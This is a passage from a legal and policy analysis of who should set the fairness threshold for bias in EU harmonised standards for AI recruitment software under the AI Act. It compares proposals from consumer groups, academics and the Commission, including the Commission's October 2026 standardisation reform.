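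Under this proposal the committee could not choose the 80% threshold, because doing so means interpreting the right to non-discrimination. Hiring criteria arguably also belong to the social partners. The committee probably could not choose the ratio either, since requiring equal selection rates instead of equal error rates also depends on a view of what equality means. It could still specify formulas, data formats and sample sizes.

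The boundary is hard to maintain even there, as the minimum group size shows. ANEC and BEUC concede that the line between technical and legal matters "can be fine" and that standardisation will never be fully shielded from societal issues. Their proposal also comes too late for the AI Act. They cite the Act's failure to define bias as an example of the vagueness they want to prevent, so the Act would presumably have failed their test. Applying the test now would leave providers without a standard on bias until Parliament and the Council wrote a more precise article.

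Gornet and Maxwell draw a similar boundary but rely more on courts than on the legislature. They point out that the standardisation regulation lists health, safety and the environment among the subjects technical specifications may cover, but not ethics or fundamental rights. More precise legislation would not fully meet their objection, because they want judges to establish violations case by case and standards to encourage good practice. The sample clause could become an instruction to calculate each group's selection rate in a set way and record the ratios. A judge would then decide whether a ratio of 75% or 85% was lawful in a particular case.

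Leaving the threshold to courts fits European discrimination law better than a fixed threshold does, but providers and authorities have to act before any judge rules. A company preparing to sell its software in December 2027 must decide whether 75% is good enough, and most rejected applicants will never sue. If the standard contains only measurements, the provider chooses the threshold first, and often no one reviews that choice.

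Committees also go beyond supporting tools. According to Gornet and Maxwell, JTC 21 has worked on "AI-enhanced nudging" and on the competence of professional AI ethicists, although the Commission requested neither. Such documents can influence what the industry regards as normal practice even if they are not cited.

### Bringing rights into standards

Marion Ho-Dac takes nearly the opposite view in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that harmonised AI standards should take fundamental rights into account, because the danger of many high-risk systems is that they may infringe those rights. A bias standard that ignored these rights would fail to address the risk it was meant to reduce. She also accepts that critics of the standardisation process have valid complaints, which the EU needs to address.

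On this view, the committee could keep a clause on selection rates if experts in discrimination law helped to write it. These experts would probably remove the unconditional "shall", because under *Bilka* an employer can justify a disparity. They might also insist on naming the protected groups. These improvements are a good reason not to exclude rights from the committee's discussions. But while a lawyer can tell the committee that EU law contains no 80% threshold, a lawyer cannot authorise it to create one.

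Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) try to avoid that problem in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*. Standards bodies could answer hard moral questions themselves, which would raise doubts about their democratic legitimacy. They could look for an existing consensus and write it down, as one major standards body has mostly done in the past. But a consensus can be wrong, and where none exists, the developers and users of AI end up deciding what fairness requires. Laux and colleagues therefore recommend "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. People closer to each use of the system could then make the moral choices knowing the relevant facts.

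The clause would replace the 80% figure with a requirement that the provider publish selection and error rates for each group, explain which disparity it tried to reduce, and state what it gave up to do so. Public reporting is a stronger requirement than a note in the instructions because unions, journalists and rival companies can read it too.

The proposal works only if the people who receive the information can act on it. In Germany, for example, a works council elected by staff must approve an employer's guidelines for selecting job applicants, and since 2021 the statute has explicitly covered guidelines drawn up with AI. A works council that saw a ratio of 70% could refuse its consent. However, it represents current employees, and applicants have no vote. In a company without a works council, the manager who buys the software may be the only local decision-maker, which is not the result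 Laux and colleagues want.

### Numbers from the legislature

Parliament and the Council could also set the threshold themselves. They have already set numerical targets in equality law. A 2022 directive set a target for members of the under-represented sex to hold 40% of non-executive director positions in listed companies, or 33% of all director positions, by the middle of 2026.

The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 is a better model for recruitment software. If an employer covered by its reporting duties finds a gap of at least 5% between women's and men's average pay in any category of workers, it must justify the gap with objective, gender-neutral criteria or correct it within six months. An employer that does neither must carry out a pay assessment with the workers' representatives. A smaller gap is not automatically lawful, because a woman who earns less for equal work can still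 sue.

Under this model, if any group's selection rate were below 80% of the highest group's, the Act could require the provider to justify or correct the difference before selling the software. An elected legislature would choose the figure, and standards bodies could work out how to measure the rates. Providers above 80% would get no presumption in their favour, which would make the clause less useful to them but much safer for applicants.

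Legislation is slow, though. The directive on company boards took ten years to pass after the Commission proposed it in 2012. Pay is also easier to compare than applications, because workers in a category do the same work or work of equal value for one employer, while applicants to different employers form very different pools. A parliament that set one ratio for all recruitment would probably have to change it later or let the Commission adjust it within fixed limits.

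### What common specifications would cure

The Commission could write the clause itself as a common specification. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it would have to consult an advisory forum in which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat, and national governments would vote on the draft in a committee. If 80% proved too lenient, everyone would know the Commission had chosen it. Members of the European Parliament could question the commissioner responsible, and a member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul the specification. Nobody can hold a CEN-CENELEC committee to account in this way.

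The Commission's officials would still face the same measurement problems as engineers, such as conflicting fairness metrics and the choice of a minimum group size. Political responsibility makes it clearer whom to blame for a poor measure of discrimination, but it does not improve the measure.

Parliament would not choose a common specification either, so the objection about essential elements would remain. Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but doing so does not block the measure. Common specifications are therefore most useful after the legislature has fixed the limits, for choices too political for a private committee but too detailed for a statute, such as which stage of recruitment to measure.

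Some public bodies are wary of common specifications. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues in *Common Specifications* that the Commission should use them only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy while it prepares and drafts them. Without such safeguards, a few officials and their consultants could write the clause with less outside comment than a standard gets at public enquiry. The Board also considers the copyright question unresolved, which could matter if the Commission wanted to reuse text from an ISO standard. KAN, a German body that deals with standardisation and safety at work, says in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that it published a critical assessment of common specifications in October 2024.

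Guidance would commit the Commission to less, because it could quickly revise guidance that proved wrong. Its planned guidelines on high-risk systems could advise authorities to ask questions whenever a ratio falls below 80%, much as American agencies have done. But guidelines give providers no presumption of conformity, and courts may disagree with them, so companies would still want a standard.

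None of the proposals discusses the sample clause. The table shows where each would most plausibly place the five decisions.

| Proposal | Whom to protect | Quantity | Measurement | Threshold | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC and BEUC | Legislature | Legislature | Standards body | Legislature | Legislature |
| Gornet and Maxwell | Existing law, as courts interpret it | Standards body, as one indicator | Standards body | Courts | Courts |
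| Ho-Dac | Existing law | Standards body, with experts on rights | Standards body | Standards body, with experts on rights | Standards body, following case law |
| Laux and colleagues | Existing law | Standards body, which would require several | Standards body | Employers and others close to the use | The same people, who can see the provider's reasons |
| Number in legislation | Legislature | Legislature | Standards body | Legislature | Authorities and courts, on grounds set in the law |
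| Common specification | Legislature | Commission | Commission | Commission | Provider, if its own solution is at least equivalent |

Nearly all proposals leave measurement to standards bodies and differ mainly on the threshold. The choice of what to measure deserves as much attention. A committee that requires only selection rates to be measured has already favoured one idea of fairness, even if a court or parliament later sets the threshold. Requiring several metrics, as disclosure would, reduces the committee's influence.

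### When a rejected applicant sues

Suppose the software shortlists 30% of men and 25% of women in the provider's tests. The women's rate is 83% of the men's, so the product meets the clause. The software marks applicants down for career gaps, and it rejects a woman who spent two years caring for a child. Without that criterion, it would shortlist 29% of women and still 30% of men, and it would find 79 of every 100 suitable applicants instead of 80.

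She would normally sue the employer, because the EU's equality directives are aimed mainly at employers. A claim against the provider is harder, whatever the standard contains. The AI Act lets her complain to a market surveillance authority and ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision, but it creates no right to damages. The EU's new product liability directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but according to a recital, discrimination alone does not trigger liability under it. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

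She would therefore need a claim under national law, such as negligence. The provider would reply that its product met a cited standard. Under the reasoning in *James Elliott*, the presumption of conformity should not bind the court, though a judge might accept compliance as evidence of reasonable care. The 83% figure does not rebut her complaint that the software could drop the career-gap criterion with very little loss. A court that applied *Bilka* to the employer could well find the criterion unnecessary.

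Under ANEC and BEUC's position, the provider could not use a committee's threshold in its defence. Under Gornet and Maxwell's division, the standard would supply reliable figures for both sides and the judge would assess them. Ho-Dac's argument would allow a clause written with experts on rights, which might give the provider a more persuasive defence, particularly if the provider had also looked for less harmful criteria.

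A numerical threshold in legislation could help or harm the applicant, depending on how the law is worded. If the law required providers to explain any ratio below 80%, she could still argue that a ratio of 83% was unjustified. If it defined 80% as sufficient for every purpose, her claim against the provider would probably fail, and she would have to challenge the legislation itself. If the Commission set the figure in a common specification, the national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission had the power to do so, without first deciding what kind of legal act a private standard is.

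Disclosure would probably help her most at the start, when she has to find out whether she has a case. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a rejected applicant in Germany could not discover whether the employer had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that EU law gave the applicant no right to that information, although a court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything. If the provider had to publish its selection rates and the effect of the career-gap criterion, the woman in the example could learn about the disparity before going to court. But she would still need the employer's own figures, because its applicants may differ from those in the provider's test data.

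### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the current one on standardisation, a reform it treats largely as economic policy. At a hearing in March, a Commission official called the revision a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic strategy, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary by the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society.

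The main changes concern speed. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal sets clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and allows interim documents to support conformity while work on the full standard continues. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

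A deadline helps when a committee is slow because its members are busy or its procedures are long. It helps less when members disagree about how much inequality to tolerate, and it may push them towards vague wording that everyone can accept. JTC 21 missed two deadlines, and a clearer third one would not have settled what "acceptable" means. Interim documents also carry a risk. An early text on how to calculate selection rates would help providers, and the committee could correct it later. But if the text contained an 80% threshold, companies would design products around that figure and resist changing it.

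The proposal also clarifies that common specifications are a "targeted fallback measure". The Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ warns in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that Omnibus IV, an earlier package of amendments to EU product laws, has a different procedure for adopting them. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ wants a single approach that keeps them as a last resort. The Commission could then adopt common specifications only where a standard is missing or inadequate, even though the best reason for having one on bias is that a private body should not choose the threshold.

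The Commission would gain more freedom to use technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions and safeguards. It could also send requests to standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ considers this perhaps the most important change. Much of the expertise in software is in such organisations. For value-laden requirements, the safeguards matter more than the speed, because an imported specification can contain another country's compromises. For example, a European committee could easily copy the 80% threshold from the four-fifths rule without the inquiry that goes with it in America.

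International standards bodies already have considerable influence on European standards. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. ANEC and BEUC had asked for the Commission to have the power to require standards bodies to draft a sensitive standard entirely within the European system.

The proposal comes closer to their wishes on openness. It would create repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law, in line with the Court's recent judgments, and strengthen the duty to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, standards organisations would have to publish a list of all stakeholders involved in developing each standard. Outsiders could then see whose interests a committee represents, if the list showed whom each consultant works for.

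Parliament and the Council now have to examine the proposal, and they could decide during the negotiations which subjects harmonised standards may cover. Interest groups are still trying to change the proposal. On 3 December the small-business organisations SBS, SMEunited and EBC used their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to call for stronger representation of small companies. The Commission's request for AI standards will almost certainly expire before any new regulation applies, so JTC 21 will probably have to settle its clauses on bias and acceptable risk under the existing rules.
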